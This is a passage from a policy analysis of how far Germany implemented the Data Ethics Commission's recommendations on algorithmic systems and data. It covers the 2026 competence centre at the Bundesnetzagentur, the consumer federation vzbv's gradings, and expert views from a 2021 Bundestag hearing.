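In recommendation 56, the commission proposed a national competence centre for algorithmic systems that would give existing supervisors technical expertise without taking over their powers. As a first step, the government commissioned a feasibility study on the supervision of algorithms in April 2020, but no centre followed for several years. In October 2020, vzbv saw no sign of government plans for one (vzbv 2020), and it was still unaware of any a year later.

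The AI Act provided a new opportunity to set up a competence centre for algorithmic systems. In October 2024, *Die Einrichtung eines Kompetenzzentrums algorithmische Systeme im Rahmen der Umsetzung der KI-VO*, written by the law professor Roth-Isigkeit (2024) for the consumer federation, examined whether German law allowed such a centre as part of implementing the act. The 2026 law then created a "coordination and competence centre" at the Bundesnetzagentur. The centre helps other authorities with complex decisions when they ask, works towards consistent answers to legal questions, and provides training. It must also involve civil society, trade unions, business and researchers.

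In June 2026 a Bundestag committee strengthened the centre's coordinating role and added a joint committee of the federal government and the states. The government's earlier draft, printed by the Bundestag, put the Bundesnetzagentur's additional costs under the whole law at about 6.2 million euros a year, but gave no separate figure for the centre.

Recommendation 56 has therefore been largely adopted, nearly seven years after the report. The main gap is again scope, because the centre deals with the AI Act and has no mandate to help a supervisor with an algorithm that does not count as AI. The government must evaluate the new structure within 18 months (by the end of January 2028) and again within three years.

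### What evidence there is of German influence

A match between an EU law and one of the Data Ethics Commission's recommendations does not show that the German government caused the match. The European Commission proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, where Germany is one of 27 member states, negotiate them. Any of these institutions could have taken the idea directly from the Data Ethics Commission's report or from elsewhere.

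The record suggests that the German government was not behind the inclusion of two of the recommendations in the AI Act, a right to an individual explanation and an assessment of effects on fundamental rights. The April 2021 draft of the act contained neither, and the European Parliament included both in its negotiating position of June 2023. The German government had been hesitant about transparency duties in 2020 and had not asked for a binding impact assessment. The German fines for breaching these duties do not show that it changed its mind, since its 2026 draft described carrying out the AI Act as mandatory.

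The case for German influence is stronger on the risk levels. The German government asked for more than two levels, in language close to the Data Ethics Commission's, and the European Commission then proposed more than two. This suggests that the recommendations shaped the German position, but it does not show that the German position changed the European one, because the European Commission already knew the five-level model when it chose a simpler plan for the White Paper. A German amendment that followed a recommendation and survived the Council negotiations would be better evidence of influence.

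In a reply to the Bundesrat in March 2021, the federal government wrote that the recommendations contained ideas it could take up where appropriate (Bundesregierung 2021). It named only one concrete result, the feasibility study of April 2020, which it had commissioned "on the basis of" the recommendations. Because of this study, the competence centre is the national decision most likely to go back to the commission. The AI Act requires member states to name supervisors and a single point of contact but does not require a competence centre, so creating one was Germany's choice. The link to the commission is still incomplete, because six years passed between the study and the law, and the consumer federation kept pressing for the centre in the meantime.

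## What outside reviewers concluded

The federal government had set no date for reporting on the 75 recommendations, but the consumer federation vzbv checked a selection of them in April 2020, October 2020 and October 2021. Other assessments come from a public hearing on the Data Strategy that the Bundestag's committee on digital affairs held on 24 February 2021.

### The consumer federation's gradings

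vzbv graded ten headings: the nine groups followed here and the proposed competence centre for algorithmic systems. It awarded one to five stars, depending on whether it thought a recommendation was not, hardly, partly, largely or fully implemented. It also gave each heading a status: not begun, begun or completed.

vzbv graded the German government and the European Commission jointly, so a low grade does not show which of them was responsible. vzbv said the competence centre was the only item that the federal government had to deliver alone. For most of the others, it expected the EU to legislate and the German government to press for this in the Council.

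The federation also gave credit for plans. In April 2020 it rated portability as partly implemented because the government intended to fund research and develop standards for social networks and messaging services. It did not explain how its grades differed, and it rated the recommendation on data trustees as both "hardly implemented" and "not begun".

vzbv published its first grading on 29 April 2020 and its second on 12 October 2020. Both came before the AI strategy update and the Data Strategy, so only the third, of 26 October 2021, could take account of the government's main answers to the commission.

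In April 2020 vzbv rated three of the ten headings as not implemented, five as hardly implemented and two as partly implemented. The table shows these ratings next to vzbv's comments from October 2021.

| Recommendation | Grade and status, April 2020 | Main comments, October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling and scoring (3, 51) | Hardly; begun | Good quality rules in the draft AI Act, but for too few systems; no clear German commitment to tighten the law |
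| Anonymisation (20) | Hardly; begun | Welcome support for research; no ban on de-anonymisation in the Data Strategy |
| Data trustees and PIMS (21) | Hardly; not begun | Welcome EU proposal, with German support; new German law on consent services |
| Data portability (22) | Partly; begun | No plans in the Data Strategy; proposed EU duties only for the largest platforms |
| Risk model (36) | Hardly; begun | Several risk levels in the draft AI Act, but too few bans and high-risk uses |
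| Labelling (45) | Hardly; begun | Duty in the draft AI Act for three kinds of system |
| Individual explanation (47) | Not; not begun | No such duty in the draft AI Act; German position too weak and non-binding |
| Published impact assessments (49) | Not; not begun | No full risk analysis or duty to publish; no German pressure for either |
| Documentation and logging (50) | Partly; begun | Duties in the draft AI Act, with German support, but for too few systems |
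| Competence centre (56) | Not; not begun | No German initiative known |

The clearest progress was on data trustees. In April 2020 vzbv could cite only plans to examine the subject. By October 2021 the European Commission had proposed rules requiring intermediaries to be neutral, and the Bundestag had passed a law on consent services that vzbv supported in principle.

vzbv had criticised the White Paper for dividing AI into only two risk classes, high-risk and the rest. The draft AI Act had more levels, but vzbv thought it largely ignored systems that could do consumers serious financial harm, such as "lie detectors" used by insurers. vzbv praised the German government for asking for finer levels of risk but saw no determined effort by the government to widen the draft's scope.

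Portability was the only topic on which the comments became clearly more negative. vzbv regretted that the Data Strategy contained no plans for it. That criticism goes too far, because the government wanted easier switching between cloud providers and, as vzbv itself noted, supported the portability duties in the proposed Digital Markets Act. It would have been fair to make the narrower complaint that the strategy left out the industry codes of conduct the commission had recommended.

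vzbv's overall verdict barely moved. Both times it concluded that the government and the European Commission were well behind the recommendations, and it suggested that both were under strong pressure from business. It repeated this suggestion in 2021 almost word for word, without giving evidence for it. The main new criticism was that the German government was too hesitant about the AI Act and should argue more firmly for the recommendations in the negotiations. Table.Media's *VZBV criticizes incomplete implementation of DEK recommendations* (2021), a news report from two days later, described the result as a "mixed picture". That is milder than the federation's own summary, but it fits the comments on the individual headings rather well.

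### The Bundestag hearing

The committee heard seven experts, all of whom welcomed the Data Strategy or at least its general direction. Most of their criticism concerned the gap between its aims and its measures. According to the Bundestag transcript, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, a law professor at the University of Bonn, said that in many respects the government had a strategy for identifying problems but not always one for solving them.

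Aline Blankertz of the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung counted 234 measures in the strategy and found that 62 percent were already running. In the first three of the strategy's four areas of action, only 37 percent described a clearly defined activity. This made it hard to tell what the government still wanted to achieve, let alone whether it had succeeded. She asked for clearly defined goals, especially for spending on data infrastructure. Her figures cover the whole strategy, so they do not measure how many of the commission's recommendations the government took up.

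Blankertz thought the government had described consumers' problems accurately but that its measures were far too weak. In her view, people had data protection rights but no effective tools for using them. Personal information management systems were meant to help, but she had signed up for several and actively used none because they let her do so little. She wanted the law to let people delegate their data rights to such a service, and she suggested supervised trials of new rules.

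She also warned that data can cause harm without identifying anyone. If a website attracts mainly people prone to depression, an advertiser can place a visitor in that group and target them without knowing their identity.

Lina Ehrig, who spoke for vzbv, called the measures rather disappointing because many were projects the government had to pursue anyway and others were reviews, research or statements of intent. She would have preferred the government to take up the commission's existing proposals, for example on de-anonymisation and on making algorithmic systems traceable. In its written statement, *Rechte der Verbraucher in der datengetriebenen Gesellschaft stärken*, vzbv welcomed a planned review of the risks of algorithmic decisions but considered it insufficient. Ehrig did credit the government with following the commission on data intermediaries, where it sought European rules instead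 of national ones.

### Why two experts read the strategy so differently

Ulrich Kelber, the Federal Data Protection Commissioner, regretted that the list of measures included very few of the commission's proposals. In his written statement, *Stellungnahme des Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2021), he listed several omissions. The government had not taken up the proposed ban on de-anonymisation, although California had recently introduced one. Of the many proposals on algorithms, it had addressed only discrimination in a narrow sense.

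Kelber also wanted stricter European rules on profiling. The GDPR restricts decisions made entirely by machines, but he said companies got round this restriction. He wanted it to apply as soon as a company builds a profile, whether or not an automated decision follows.

Dirk Heckmann, a law professor at the Technical University of Munich, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Gutachterliche Stellungnahme für den Ausschuss Digitale Agenda des Deutschen Bundestages*, Heckmann (2021) praised the government for using the work of the Data Ethics Commission and two other advisory bodies instead of redoing it. He cited the data trustee, the review of a legal framework for personal information management systems, and the rejection of data ownership.

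Heckmann and Kelber disagreed partly because they counted different things. Heckmann counted the review as an example of the government following the commission, although the government had promised only to examine the idea. Kelber was looking for measures that would put a proposal into effect. Heckmann also gave only a handful of examples, whereas Kelber had the commission's whole report in mind. The government could have used several of the commission's ideas and still left out most of them.

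The two experts also understood the term "data trustee" differently. According to Kelber, the commission had discussed only one model, a service that helps citizens exercise their data protection rights. The government also used the term for other intermediaries, including those that arrange data exchanges between companies. Heckmann could therefore conclude that the government was adopting the commission's proposal, while Kelber considered the government's version broader and riskier. He warned of "massive" risks if trustees managed large pools of data that could be linked to individuals.

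Heckmann also had less faith in legislation. He pointed out that many of the measures were practical projects, and he thought regulation could sometimes hold back desirable digital change. He saw research on anonymisation as a good response to the danger of de-anonymisation, and thought any remaining risk had to be weighed against the fundamental rights that data can help protect, such as the right to health care. Kelber welcomed the research too, but also wanted the ban.

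Kelber's approach is more useful for judging adoption, because the government can do nothing after a review. But "very few" was his impression, and he gave no count. He was also judging only the Data Strategy, which could be expected to include few of the recommendations because the government had left algorithmic systems largely to its AI strategy and the EU.

### The reply from the governing parties

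Government representatives attended the hearing, but the transcript contains no reply from a ministry. Tankred Schipanski, a CDU/CSU member of the Bundestag, defended the strategy. He was pleased that every expert had praised it and insisted that its measures were concrete. He said it contained reviews because the government could not decide alone and parliament had to make the laws. This does not explain why the government announced a review of some subjects and a bill on others. Members from the FDP, the Greens and the Left said they had heard the experts differently.

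Jens Zimmermann of the SPD, the other governing party, confirmed that the coalition had wanted the commission's results to inform the strategy. He asked Kelber what else the strategy should have included. Kelber repeated his call for a criminal offence of de-anonymisation. He also suggested examining whether algorithms that prepare decisions for people needed their own rules, since he considered them a blind spot in the GDPR.

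### The case for adopting less

The digital industry association Bitkom described the commission's report as an important contribution in its 2020 response to the 75 recommendations, *Stellungnahme zum Abschlussbericht der DEK*.

At the hearing, the main arguments for restraint in regulation concerned data trustees. Specht-Riemenschneider explained that the term covers very different services. Some store data, some only pass them on, and others anonymise them or analyse them in a protected environment and release only the results. She wanted researchers to sort these models first and work out which rules each needed. Trustees were already developing slowly, and she feared that regulating them all heavily at once would slow them further. Blankertz worried that regulation would burden small providers.

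Ehrig agreed that one set of rules would not suit every model, but wanted common duties to prevent conflicts of interest. If users have to pay an intermediary, fewer will sign up. If the companies receiving the data pay, the intermediary has a reason to extract as much data from users as possible. She concluded that an intermediary should have no commercial interest of its own, but did not say who should fund it. This is a serious problem for the commission's proposal, because a service that meets the strictest neutrality conditions can still fail for lack of income.

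The case for restraint was weaker on anonymisation. Specht-Riemenschneider, who had not been a member of the commission and wanted organisations to share more data, supported both of the commission's legal proposals on it, the criminal offence and the legal presumption. She argued that hospitals, for example, often refuse to share data because they are unsure of the law. She considered the government's plans for technical solutions and standards important but not enough.

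### The reviewers' interests and limits

vzbv and Kelber were both judging the fate of recommendations they had helped to write. The federation also turned the report into a list of tasks for the government, vzbv's *Handlungsempfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (2020). It chose which recommendations to grade. It argued that they reflected a broad consensus in society, and it explained why each one mattered to consumers, but it did not weigh what they would cost.

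In *Alle meine Daten*, a lecture on the report, Kelber (2019) said he had been a member of the commission since taking office that January. His office had contributed the demand that personal information management systems serve only their users and earn nothing from the data. He also wanted data protection authorities to take a leading role in supervising data intermediaries, which would have added to the duties of authorities like his own.

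These interests don't make the criticism wrong. Heckmann had also been a member of the commission, and he praised the strategy. The critics' main factual claims are also correct, since the Data Strategy contains neither a ban on de-anonymisation nor a measure to tighten the law on scoring. The critics sometimes contradict each other because they looked at different texts. Kelber complained that the Data Strategy contained no measures to standardise anonymisation, while vzbv looked at the government's intentions in both strategies and credited it with wanting to promote standards.

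Some of the criticism soon became outdated. Frederick Richter, head of the data protection foundation Stiftung Datenschutz, regretted at the hearing that rules on personal information management systems had been dropped from a draft telecommunications law, but the final act included rules on consent services. vzbv published its last grading more than two years before the EU adopted the AI Act. Two of its most negative comments, on individual explanations and impact assessments, were about a draft of the act, and the EU later added versions of both. In the same grading, vzbv hoped that Germany would equip its future AI supervisor to act as the competence centre, and in 2026 the Bundestag placed such a centre at the Bundesnetzagentur.
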